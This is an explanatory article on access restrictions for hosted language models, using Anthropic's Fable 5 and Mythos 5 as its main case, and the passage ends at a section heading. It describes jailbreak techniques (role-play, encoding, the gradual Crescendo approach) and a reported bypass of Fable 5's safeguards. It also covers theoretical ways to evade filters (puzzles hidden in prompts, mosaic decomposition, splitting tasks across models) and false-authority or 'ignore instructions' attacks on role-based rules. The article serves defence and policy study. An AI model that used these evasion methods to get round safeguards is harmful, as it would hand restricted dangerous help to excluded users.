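# Restricting a deployed language model to some users when safeguards can be jailbroken

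## What it means to restrict a deployed model to some users

A large language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and then writes, translates, summarises or programs on request. Companies that sell the use of these models to the public sometimes have to exclude some people. For example, a service for adults has to exclude children, and a government may forbid a company to serve citizens of other countries. A company may also have to restrict a model that finds flaws in software, because it is as useful to intruders as to the people who guard against them. An *access restriction* is a rule that allows only some users to use a model or one of its abilities. The users it allows are the *permitted group*, and the others are the *excluded group*.

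The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity. The two share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. On 12 June the US government imposed a rule of this kind, barring foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic responded by suspending both for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the government had lifted its controls. Fortune (2026) also reported the ban and the return.

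### How a provider serves a model

Fable 5 is a hosted model, which means it runs on computers the provider controls. A user opens an account and either logs in through a website or app or connects their own program through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules for exchanging data between programs. The user's text, called the input or prompt, goes to the provider's servers with credentials that identify the account. The model computes a reply, and the servers send it back. The provider keeps the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), so the user never has a copy of the model.

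*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes restricting access to a model as giving people a tool without the information needed to rebuild it, and compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. GPT-3 is the paper's early example. OpenAI opened it only to approved users and limited what they could build with it. A provider that hosts its model can refuse an account or a request and withdraw an ability that later turns out to be dangerous.

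A provider that hands out the model as a file gives up most of this control. It cannot take the file back, and recipients can copy it to anyone. Holding back part of the release helps little. Shevlane describes DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users could get no text from it without that code, but they could find a substitute online and then use the whole chatbot. In practice, a provider therefore has to host the model to decide user by user who can use it.

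### Safety training, safety classifiers and jailbreaks

Developers begin to limit a model's behaviour during training. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes the common method, in which people rate the model's outputs and training shifts the model towards the kind they rated well. Developers also write attacks and train the model to refuse them. This training makes the model more likely to refuse but doesn't guarantee that it will, because developers find it hard to specify the behaviour they want precisely enough to cover everything users ask.

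Most large providers therefore add more safeguards after deployment. A *safety classifier* is a separate AI system, or a small detector that monitors the model's internal activity, that flags or blocks harmful exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair of them, one for the user's input and one for the model's reply as it is generated. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) combines such systems with linear probes, which are small detectors of the model's internal activity. When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, an older model called Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified of the switch, according to the launch announcement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

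Classifiers sometimes miss harmful requests and sometimes block harmless ones, which are called *false positives*. Providers deliberately accept some false positives so that fewer harmful requests get through. The *safety margin* is the range of requests they block for this reason, which are probably harmless but don't look plainly safe. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any model it had launched before, and expected the refusals to frustrate users.

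A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model so that it gives help its safeguards are meant to withhold. Kumari's *Explained* describes the usual techniques. A user may ask the model to play a character who isn't bound by any rules, or may hide the request in odd spellings or a translation. Another approach, which Microsoft named Crescendo, starts with innocent questions and moves in small steps towards the forbidden one. Microsoft reported that it could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. Kumari adds that a successful jailbreak does not in itself mean that anyone has broken into the company's systems or stolen its data. A jailbroken chatbot with no access to other systems gives help it should have withheld, but the damage can go further when the model has access to files, databases or other software.

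Jailbreaks vary greatly in how much help they release. A *universal jailbreak* removes the safeguards across a wide range of requests, while a *narrow jailbreak* works only for a specific task or circumstance. Anthropic also describes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin and so release something that was probably harmless. The harm also depends on *uplift*, which is what a model adds to a user's abilities beyond the tools already available. If a jailbroken model points out a software flaw that free scanning tools also detect, the attacker has gained almost nothing.

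Providers try to find jailbreaks before others do by *red-teaming*, which means having people or programs try to defeat the safeguards. The most demanding tests use *adaptive attacks*, which the tester designs against the specific defence being tested. Red-teaming can find weaknesses but cannot prove that none remain. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that thousands of hours of red-teaming found no universal jailbreak, but the company still expected that someone would eventually find one.

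### Who, what and by which check

A complete access restriction specifies who is restricted, what they can't access, and how to identify them. The June order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from all access to two named models, but no others. Identifying them was the weak point, because Anthropic could not establish a user's citizenship at the moment of use.

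Customers had the same gap. The law firm Steptoe observed that, in the extreme case, global companies might have to assign AI tools to staff by citizenship instead of by role. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, advised companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of the people using AI. Probably only a few employers had built such controls into a chatbot login before June 2026.

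The check can happen at two points. An *account-level restriction* denies an account access to the model before any software reads the user's text, based on facts about the person, such as age, citizenship or employer. A *capability-level restriction* lets the user into the model but withholds certain kinds of help, based on the text of the conversation. Fable 5's cyber and biology safeguards are both capability-level restrictions. Under the biology safeguards, a classifier sends harmful and ambiguous requests to a less capable model, as Anthropic explains in its description of how it later loosened them.

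Shevlane had made a similar distinction between "procedural" controls, which govern how users get access to the system, and "software-level" controls inside it. A developer who does not want a model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical material from the training data, or could vet users and turn away those who want it for diagnosis. Developers can also combine the two kinds of control. In another of Shevlane's examples, Google's image-analysis service recognised only the faces of a fixed set of celebrities, and Google limited which customers could use the feature.

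Cybersecurity needs both because much of it is *dual use*, meaning that the same help can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. A tester hired by a bank to break into its network and a criminal trying to rob the bank may type the same request. Anthropic writes in a post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards that the two differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier that has access only to the conversation can seldom establish either. Fable 5 therefore blocks such work for all public users, and Anthropic expects to keep blocking it until it can better limit access to people it knows are acting in good faith.

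For those people, a provider can run a *trusted access programme*, which gives vetted users a model with fewer safeguards. The first users of Mythos 5 got access this way. Anthropic kept the same division for the successors it released in September 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was generally available, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences.

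The table below compares four groups of users on two abilities, using Anthropic's models of June 2026 as the example. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The row for minors assumes an adults-only service.

| User group | Everyday help, such as writing or debugging | High-risk cyber help, such as developing exploits | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public user | Open | Withheld | Capability level: a classifier reads the conversation |
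| Vetted security professional | Open | Open for defensive work, through Mythos 5 | Account level: vetting before admission |
| Minor | Closed | Closed | Account level: an age check |
| Barred foreign national | Closed on both models | Closed on both models | Account level: a nationality check, which Anthropic lacked |

For the public user, the provider can decide whether to answer from the wording of the request alone. In the other rows, it has to know something about the person, which it usually learns from documents. Gizmodo reported in June that Anthropic had added a clause to its privacy policy saying users may have to prove their age or identity "in certain circumstances" with a government-issued ID.

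A person can also fall into more than one row. A security professional with access to Mythos 5 who was a foreign national was permitted under Anthropic's programme but excluded under the government's order, and the order prevailed. A provider with several restrictions in force needs to decide in advance which takes precedence.

### Three ways for a restriction to fail

A restriction can fail through wrongful admission, where an excluded person gets past the check. For example, a fifteen-year-old might upload a parent's driving licence and receive an adult account. The model then behaves as it should for the user the provider believes it is serving, and the conversation may look normal.

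The restriction can also fail because a permitted person passes something on. An employee with access to a restricted model might lend a colleague the login or paste the model's replies into an email. The check correctly admitted the employee, but the person who benefits never went through it. Hosting keeps the weights on the provider's servers, but the replies are ordinary text that users can easily copy and share.

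A permitted user could in principle also collect enough of the model's replies to train another model on them, then give that model to people the provider had shut out. This is called distillation, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Fable 5's launch classifiers covered attempts at distillation as well as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

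The remaining failure, extraction, is the only one of the three that is a jailbreak. It occurs when an excluded person can prompt some version of the model that still has the withheld ability, and gets that version to use it. Fable 5 met both conditions for extraction, since the public can prompt it and it shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so only safeguards block the stronger cyber abilities. Someone with no account cannot extract anything because they cannot prompt any version. If a blocked request is diverted to Opus 4.8, a user who jailbreaks Opus 4.8 can get only what that model is able to do.

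Extraction remains a practical problem across the industry. The research organisation FAR.AI tested models on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, using jailbreaks that anyone can readily find. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that multiple frontier models still fall short of what it calls a minimal standard.

A remedy for one of these failures does little for the others. Better classifiers will not reveal that an account holder is fifteen, and even a flawless passport check will not stop a verified adult from trying jailbreaks. Identity checks do help somewhat against extraction, though indirectly, because banning an account for repeated attempts is more effective when the same person cannot open a new one.

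The government conflated the two problems in its June 2026 order. By Anthropic's account, the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and prompted the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said the same day that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, so the link between the report and the order rests largely on the company's word. If the link is right, the government was worried about extraction and responded with an account-level restriction based on citizenship. Anthropic wrote that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", an obstacle to obeying the order narrowly that was unrelated to jailbreaks.

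A working nationality check would have let Anthropic keep Fable 5 running for Americans, but any of them could have tried the technique described in the Amazon report. The classifier that Anthropic trained afterwards blocks that technique in nearly all cases, regardless of who tries it, but doesn't help the company tell citizens from foreigners.

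## Why requests in ordinary language resist exact access rules

Most computer systems can enforce an access rule exactly. On a shared office computer, the operating system keeps a record for each file of who may read, change or run it. When someone tries to open the payroll file, the system checks the user against the file's record and allows or refuses the attempt, with the same result every time.

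Databases work the same way with finer divisions. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) formalize the rule in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*. Each user u has a set of permitted tables, T_u, and a set of permitted columns, C_u(t), in each permitted table t. A query complies if every table it uses is in T_u and every column it uses from a table t is in C_u(t). If a clerk may see the table of students but not its column of email addresses, the system refuses any query that needs the addresses. Administrators usually assign permissions to roles, such as clerk or doctor, so that they don't have to write a separate rule for each person.

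The check is exact because the user has logged in, every object has a name in a finite catalogue, and only a few actions exist. A capability-level restriction on a language model has to work from the text of a conversation, which doesn't reliably identify the user, the object or the action.

### What free text takes away

People can phrase the same request in a practically unlimited number of ways, so no one can write a list that covers them all. By contrast, a computer can check text exactly if it only has to look for items on a list. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a filter that compares each reply with a fixed set of known secrets and blocks any reply containing one. No secret got past the filter in the paper's tests, but such a simple comparison would miss a secret that the model had rewritten in another form.

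*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, makes the same point about blocking known bad phrases. The post covers prompt injection, a problem close to jailbreaking, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the model to approve the application. Databases once had a similar weakness, because attackers could type commands into a web form. Engineers fixed it by making the database treat form input as data, never as a command. A language model has no such boundary, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far.

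An access rule written into a model's instructions reaches the model as text, just as the user's message does, and nothing in the model guarantees that it will follow the rule when the two conflict. Klisura and colleagues found that models applied role-based rules less reliably as the rules grew longer and more complex.

A model's harmful abilities are also harder to single out. A company can lock its payroll file, but a model has no separate file containing its ability to attack networks. It uses the same weights to write an exploit and to repair a web page. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats the set of harmful aims as unknowable in advance, so nobody can give a monitoring system a complete list of them.

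Even a carefully written rule may depend on facts outside the conversation. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to refuse to find software flaws that other widely available models can't find, but doesn't seek to ban all flaw-finding, because defenders need it. Whether a reply breaks this rule depends partly on what competing models can do at the time, so a reply that breaks it now could comply a few months later.

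Dual use also makes exact rules difficult, because people with legitimate and harmful purposes can send the same request. Suppose that 1,000 people send an identical request for help in breaking into a company's network. Of these, 990 work for the company and have permission to test its defences, while ten are criminals. If a filter sees only the text, blocking every request produces 990 false positives, and allowing every request helps ten criminals. Blocking half at random would produce about 495 false positives and help about five criminals. A more accurate text classifier would do no better, because the requests are identical.

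A longer conversation may help somewhat, but a criminal can claim to have a contract with the company just as an honest tester might. The provider can choose whether to err toward refusing honest testers or toward helping criminals, or it can ask to see the contract, which makes the restriction partly an account-level one.

### Whether an algorithm can judge meaning

Some requests are harmful whoever sends them. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no classifier, however good, could apply a rule against even these requests without error. They distinguish rules about the form of a text, such as a ban on certain words, from rules about its meaning.

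Their argument begins with computer programs, which language models often write. A provider may want to forbid programs that do certain things when they run. In 1953 the mathematician H. G. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. So no filter can correctly sort every program into permitted and forbidden.

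Even a simple access rule can be impossible to apply exactly. Suppose a provider bans programs that print the word "hello", and a user asks about a program that carries out a long calculation and prints "hello" only if the calculation ends. To apply the ban, the filter must determine whether the calculation ends. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can do this for all programs. Running the program for an hour doesn't settle it, since the calculation might end a minute later.

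Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply in practice, because real computers have limited memory and real models produce outputs of limited length. But they argue that judging what a program will do is still hard, and give the example of malicious software, which is difficult to detect because its writers try to hide it.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026), a preprint, considers a model that can produce any finite text. For such a model, an error-free filter is possible if the rule is *decidable*, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether a text breaks it, and impossible if the rule isn't. A ban on a fixed list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would perform a harmful action is not, so every filter for the second ban makes infinitely many mistakes. If such a filter lets nothing forbidden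 through, it must block infinitely many permitted texts.

A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them rarely. Amer and colleagues prove that for any pattern of use and any error rate above zero, there is a filter that blocks all forbidden text and wrongly blocks permitted text less often than that rate. The filter only has to classify correctly the finite set of texts that make up nearly all use, and it can block everything else. The proof shows that such a filter exists, but if the rule is undecidable, no single algorithm can build one from every such set of texts.

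A low average error rate is also weak evidence that a filter will stop attackers, who choose their requests to get past it. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound of α × σ × λ on the expected loss per use, where α is the share of uses that are hostile, σ is the probability that a hostile user obtains a forbidden output, and λ is the least loss that such an output causes. The bound holds however rarely the filter errs on average. For example, if one use in 10,000 is hostile, half of the hostile uses succeed, and each success costs $1 million, the expected loss is $50 per use.

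Another argument by Glukhov and colleagues does cover outputs of limited length. They assume that a model can encode its output in any reversible code a user requests, and that the user may know a code the provider doesn't. They also assume that coded text is as forbidden as the original if the recipient can decode it.

These premises imply that any innocent sentence could be a coded version of a forbidden one. Two friends might agree that "the train was late" means "I got the job", and a stranger who overheard it would learn nothing about the job. A provider can't rule out such an agreement for any sentence. A filter that reads only outputs and has to be right in every possible case must therefore forbid everything or permit everything.

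In practice, almost everyone who mentions a late train means a train, so a filter that takes the phrase literally will seldom be wrong. The user also has to tell the model which code to use, and the provider can inspect that instruction. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their argument doesn't apply to systems that examine inputs and outputs together, and they don't consider detectors of a model's internal activity. The safeguards in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described earlier, use both approaches. Models also make mistakes when they follow complicated instructions, although a tool for running code makes this less likely.

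### Filters weaker than the model

Providers want filters that cost much less to run than the model, because every request has to pass through them. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study whether such filters can be reliable. They argue that a filter as powerful as the model would make little sense, because the provider could use it in place of the model and would then need a way to make the filter safe.

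Their main theorem concerns filters that read prompts, and it has four premises:

- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- Its designers can send the model prompts and see the replies, but the filter has no full access to the model's internal workings.
- Innocent prompts vary enough that the choice between ordinary wordings can carry a hidden message.
- *Time-lock puzzles* exist.

A time-lock puzzle seals a message so that opening it takes a known amount of computation. In the version that Ball and colleagues use, the solver squares a number again and again. Each step needs the result of the last, so using many computers at once isn't faster. Whoever makes the puzzle knows a shortcut and can prepare it quickly.

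Ball and colleagues use these puzzles to construct a model and a set of hostile prompts. Each prompt reads like an innocent one but hides a request inside a puzzle. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and carry out the request. The filter doesn't, and without solving the puzzle it cannot distinguish the hostile prompts from innocent ones. They prove that such a model and such prompts exist for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts.

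Another theorem in the paper covers filters that read the model's replies, including filters that run for longer than the model does. For any model, Ball and colleagues construct a second model and a standard of harm under which the second model's replies are harmful. No efficient filter can tell these replies from the first model's. They are thinking of harm that is hard to see in the text, such as a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

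Both theorems prove only that such models exist. The model in the first theorem searches its prompts for hidden puzzles and solves them, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived. The theorem is not evidence that any commercial model behaves this way, and it provides no estimate of how often a real filter would fail. It also depends on a cryptographic assumption that researchers consider plausible but have not proved.

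In reply, Ball and colleagues point to the history of cryptography, where weaknesses that looked artificial have led to real attacks. In 2016 a thief took more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network by using a flaw once regarded as a theoretical curiosity. The example is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, but it can't show how likely a similar attack on a language model is.

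The restriction on what the filter can see matters more to a provider that hosts its own model, because the provider can inspect the model's internal activity. In the constructed case, the model has to do slow work to recover the sealed request before it can obey, so a detector inside the model might find the request once it is recovered. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot ensure safety on their own, but they do not prove that a detector inside it would succeed.

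None of these results limits how difficult a provider can make an attack. A jailbreak that takes an expert months to find, and that the provider can then block, is a much smaller problem than one anybody can copy from a website. Amer and colleagues recommend that a rule about meaning state how many errors are acceptable, under what use and against which attacker. A provider can test such a claim, but no amount of testing could establish that a filter will never fail.

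A provider can still enforce exact access rules if it gives up free text. Glukhov and colleagues describe an email assistant that accepts only approved request templates, such as "Find all emails from [sender]". The provider can check every template in advance, but the assistant loses most of what makes a language model useful. If its replies are also fixed for each template, a lookup table could replace it.

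When a model operates other software, a monitor can stop every action on a list, such as deleting a file, without judging the text that led to it. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor can be exact if it observes every action and can stop each one in time. These are the same conditions under which a file permission works. The monitor doesn't help when the reply itself is harmful, because it would have to judge the text before the user received it.

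### Combining permitted answers

A filter could judge every request correctly and still fail to protect the information the rule is meant to protect. Suppose a company's database gives average salaries for groups but refuses requests for one person's salary. A user asks for the average salary in a department of ten employees, including the manager, and the database answers 50,000. The user then asks for the average of the nine employees other than the manager, and the database answers 48,000. From these two averages, the user can calculate that the manager earns 68,000.

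The ten salaries add up to 500,000 and the nine to 432,000, so the manager earns 68,000. The database followed its rule for both queries, and neither was for the manager's salary.

Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models have the same weakness. A user can divide a forbidden task into harmless parts, ask for each in a separate conversation and put the answers together. They call this a *mosaic prompt*. A filter that judges each request alone has no basis for refusing any of them. This argument doesn't depend on Rice's theorem or on hidden codes. A mosaic prompt differs from a jailbreak because no safeguard has to fail, so stronger resistance to jailbreaks doesn't solve the problem.

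The follow-up paper, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), measures the information a user gains over a series of answers. If p₀ is the user's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before the series, and p₁ is their confidence afterwards, the leak is p₁ × log(p₁/p₀). A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 counts a hundred times as much as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, although both are ninefold, because only the first leaves the user fairly sure of the answer. In the paper's tests, dividing up a question extracted more information than an established jailbreaking method did.

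The paper compares this problem with the history of database privacy. Organisations used to publish records with the names removed, and researchers then identified people from unusual combinations of the remaining details. *Differential privacy*, a response to this, adds random noise to answers so that no individual's data affects them much.

In a simplified version, the database protects the manager by adding random noise of up to 500 in either direction to each average. The total for ten people may then be wrong by up to 5,000 and the total for nine by up to 4,500, so the user can tell only that the manager's salary is between 58,500 and 77,500. An honest user still learns the department's average to within one per cent. The protection weakens if users can repeat a query and average out fresh noise, so the database also has to limit what it reveals over many queries.

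A salary average is still useful with a little noise added, but noise is harder to add to written help because a slightly wrong program may not run. The 2024 paper proposes a system that sometimes returns a blank answer instead of adding noise. If the most revealing answer could leak one unit of information and the limit is 0.1, the system gives the real answer one time in ten. Under the paper's simplest conditions, keeping the total leak from ten answers within 0.1 would mean giving each real answer only one time in a hundred. Wherever the system applies this method, honest users get blank answers at the same rate and lose that share of the benefit.

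Glukhov and colleagues also prove a more general trade-off between limiting leaks and serving honest users. Honest users lose the most when their questions are closely related to the forbidden one, as with a researcher working on defences against a disease, and may lose little when their questions are unrelated.

Combining answers works only if the user knows which parts to ask for and how they fit together. A model allowed to print any letter could in principle spell out any forbidden text, one letter at a time, but a user who knew which letters to request would already have the text. The 2023 paper therefore recommends judging the practical risk case by case. For some tasks, the parts are easy to find but assembling them takes expertise, so harmless answers about the parts would help a novice little.

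### What monitoring recovers, and where it stops

The salary database could protect the manager by recording earlier queries. After giving the average for all ten employees, it could refuse to give the average for nine of them. A model provider can similarly examine a whole conversation, or all of an account's conversations, instead of judging each request alone. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a monitor that checks for harmful patterns across many separate conversations. The monitor reduced misuse, but attackers who split up their requests could still often get past it.

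An account's history can also supply some of the context that a single request lacks. Months of work on the same company's software would be some evidence that a user maintains it, but not proof, since someone could steal the account or deliberately build up an innocent history.

Monitoring becomes much weaker when requests come from several accounts. Suppose one account asks for the average of ten salaries and another asks for the average of the same salaries without the manager's. The database has the same record whether the accounts belong to one person, who can then calculate the manager's salary, or to two colleagues who never discuss the answers and so don't learn it.

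*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a provider needs further evidence or controls here, such as a reliable way to link accounts to the same person or a cost for opening new ones. Identity checks also help, but they cannot stop two verified people from sharing their answers.

Another approach is to group requests by their content. *TwinGate* (2026) describes a system that looks for related requests in traffic from many users without relying on their identities. This can reveal a pattern that no single account shows. However, a hundred students with the same assignment may also send related requests, and a system that treated them as one person could mistake their coursework for an attack.

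A user can also divide the work between several models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes a user who gives the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a capable model with strong safeguards, and the easy but malicious parts to a weaker model that will do them. In the paper's experiments, such combinations produced harmful material at much higher rates than either model alone.

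The provider of the capable model would see only harmless requests, possibly all from one verified account. The other requests might go to a competitor, whose records the provider can't normally examine. If the weaker model runs on the user's own computer, no provider has a record of those requests.

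## Choosing where to enforce the restriction

A provider can enforce an access restriction at several points, from the login page to the model's weights, and its choice determines what an excluded user has to get past. The user may get past a login check with a borrowed password, or past a classifier with a jailbreak. Neither method helps if the model the user reaches never had the withheld ability.

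The table below compares five designs, which providers can combine.

| Where the rule applies | What an excluded user must defeat | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions of one model, the fuller one behind an account check | The account check, or the public version's safeguards | Unvetted professionals get weaker help | A jailbreak of the public version |
| One service, with safeguards that depend on the user's credentials | The credential check, or the classifier | Verification, and records of who asked what | The classifier misses restricted content |
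| Role rules that the model itself applies | The model's handling of the rule | Wrong decisions, especially under long rules | A false claim of authority works |
| Parts or settings of the model that credentials unlock | The key, or the mechanism that suppresses the knowledge | Extra training or slower replies | Knowledge still in the weights leaks |
| A model without the ability or the data | The barrier around some other model or file | Permitted users need a second source | The removal was incomplete |

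### Two versions of one model

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 follow this design. A user's account determines which model they can use, and Mythos 5 has its cyber safeguards lifted.

Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 to repair a web page and then to write an exploit for a flaw in it. Fable 5 repairs the page, but a classifier flags the exploit request, so Opus 4.8 handles it instead and may refuse. If the programmer had a Mythos 5 account, the stronger model would handle both requests.

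The fallback makes false positives less disruptive, because a user whose harmless question triggers a classifier still gets an answer from a capable model. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. That figure includes the many people who never ask about exploits or viruses. A biologist would have encountered the fallback far more often, because Fable 5 at first sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

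An excluded user can try to obtain a Mythos 5 account or to jailbreak Fable 5, which has the same underlying abilities. Training a weaker model for the public would make the jailbreak pointless. But Anthropic would have to build and maintain a second model, and the public's model would probably be worse at ordinary work too.

OpenAI made a similar division in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would give the model's full cyber abilities only to a small group of testers. OpenAI plans to widen access with less restrictive cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

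Separate versions become awkward as a provider restricts more areas. Anthropic also planned a version for biologists that removed the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept the cyber safeguards. Each area that a provider restricts separately doubles the number of possible versions, so ten areas would allow 1,024.

### One service with safeguards that depend on the user

A provider can avoid separate versions of the model by looking up the user's credentials whenever a classifier detects restricted content. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes such a scheme, in which the provider first works with experts to sort sensitive content into categories and decide what proof each category requires. In the paper's biology example, anyone may ask for basic knowledge, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and details of the proteins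 on a virus's surface require a biosafety certificate.

A classifier then assigns each reply to a category while the model generates it. If the user lacks the credential for that category, the system stops the reply and shows which one is needed. When the classifier's confidence is low, the system can let the model finish but hold the reply for review before the user sees it.

The categories are difficult to draw. A heading such as "dangerous pathogens" would cover much harmless work, so Wybitul suggests dividing the handling of a pathogen into procurement, cultivation, purification and the use of equipment, and having experts rate each part by how often it serves harmful ends. The Chemical Weapons Convention set a precedent by listing the ingredients of controlled compounds as well as the compounds themselves. Wybitul accepts that some harmful tasks may be harder to divide this way, because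 harmless work may need every part of them.

The scheme can only help users whose questions the model already refuses, such as a virologist who can now verify and get an answer. It burdens people who could previously ask freely. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, and that an identity check costs less than $2 per user. For comparison, he cites a wrongful refusal rate of about 0.5% for Constitutional Classifiers.

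The 0.85%, like the 95% figure for Fable 5, is an average over all users. Nearly all of a virologist's questions might need verification, but the virologist has to verify only once. Some researchers could not verify because their countries don't issue the required certificate, and Wybitul proposes manual approval for them. The scheme also produces records that link named people to sensitive questions, which someone could leak or use for surveillance.

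Wybitul's argument that attackers would need real credentials instead of clever prompts holds only if the classifier recognises restricted content however they disguise it. An attacker who gets the model to describe a viral protein in a form that the classifier misclassifies needs no certificate. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes a similar scheme for exploit development, lists as requirements both safeguards that classify requests accurately and resist jailbreaks, and a system that authenticates trusted researchers and monitors what they do.

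Wybitul notes that a classifier is sometimes less capable than the model it checks, because it has to work quickly, and that attackers can exploit the difference. His paper proposes the scheme but does not test it.

The design offers some protection against mosaic prompts. The system refuses ambiguous requests by default, so a user without credentials can't collect the parts that fall into a restricted category. A stolen account is also less useful, because it gives access only to the categories its owner was verified for.

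### Role rules that the model applies

Companies that give employees a chatbot face a smaller version of the same problem, since a clerk and a finance director may ask about the same accounts. The easiest solution is to have the model enforce the rule about who can see what. A developer can write the user's role and permissions into the model's instructions, or train the model further (*fine-tune* it) on examples of requests to answer and refuse. An excluded employee then only has to get the model to misapply the rule to gain access.

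Klisura and colleagues measured how often models apply such rules wrongly. They used Spider and BIRD, two public collections of questions about databases, and defined four roles for each of 233 databases, with access ranging from everything to a few non-sensitive tables. An ordinary program determined the correct decision for each of about 55,000 combinations of question and role.

They scored the models with a measure called F1. It combines precision P, the share of a model's refusals that were correct, with recall R, the share of forbidden requests that it refused:

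F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With the rules in its instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 91.2% and a recall of 70.8% on Spider, for an F1 of 0.80. It allowed nearly three in ten forbidden requests, even though these were plain questions with no tricks.

Dividing the work between two models, with GPT-4o-mini in both roles, raised recall to 86.2% and F1 to 0.88. The first model wrote a database query without considering the rules, and the second checked that query against the user's permissions.

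Fine-tuning gave the best result on Spider, an F1 of 0.93 for a small open model called Mistral-7B. The fine-tuned model scored only 0.66 on BIRD, which was not part of its training. Without fine-tuning, Mistral-7B scored 0.82 on BIRD when a second copy checked its queries. This suggests that a company might have to retrain the model when its databases change.

On BIRD, the two-model system's score fell from 0.90 under the shortest policies to 0.69 under the longest, and the fine-tuned model's score fell from 0.77 to 0.55.

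The program that supplied the correct answers could also enforce them. A company could use it to check each query the model writes before the database runs it, and the check would be exact. Role rules inside a model make more sense where no such program exists, such as when a chatbot summarises a meeting.

*OrgAccess*, a 2025 benchmark by Sanyal and colleagues, tests models on invented organisations with hierarchies and permissions. According to a summary by Klisura and colleagues, even strong models of the time, such as GPT-4.1, struggled when several rules applied at once.

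Employees may also lie about their role. Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, using two invented companies with 20 roles each. In one, a chief executive supervised everyone directly, and the other had department managers in between. For each company they built one set of requests from an existing public collection and another with a language model. The system added the user's true role to the start of every prompt, where the user couldn't change it.

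The best models tested made the right decision on about 90% of ordinary requests, but most of their errors were the dangerous kind, granting unauthorised requests. On the requests from the public collection, the most accurate model denied 4.7% of authorised requests and granted 18.9% of unauthorised ones. The models almost always refused roles from outside the company, but they more often wrongly granted requests from employees who lacked the necessary rank.

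For the jailbreak test, Almheiri and colleagues put a misleading phrase before each forbidden request. Some phrases claimed the user was the chief executive, some imitated the system's own role label, and others told the model to ignore its instructions. They tested Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model they had fine-tuned to grant or deny access. They trained one version without such phrases and another with 100 added examples. The table shows the share of jailbreak attempts that each version correctly denied.

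| Company and source of requests | Trained without jailbreak examples | Trained with them |
|---|---|---|
| No managers, public collection | 71% | 98% |
| With managers, public collection | 69% | 70% |
| No managers, generated requests | 89% | 96% |
| With managers, generated requests | 51% | 83% |
| Average | 70% | 87% |

Training on jailbreaks reduced the attacks' average success rate from 30% to 13%, but made almost no difference in one case. The test attacks were of the same kinds as the training examples, so the improvement may not carry over to a translated request or a gradual approach like Crescendo. Claiming to be the boss is one of the first things an employee would try, and a 13% success rate for it is high.

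These studies used small or older models and mostly artificial rules. A large model of late 2026 might apply the same rules much more reliably. But a determined attacker would try much harder than the attackers in these tests, so the figures can't predict how a commercial service would perform.

### Parts of a model that credentials unlock

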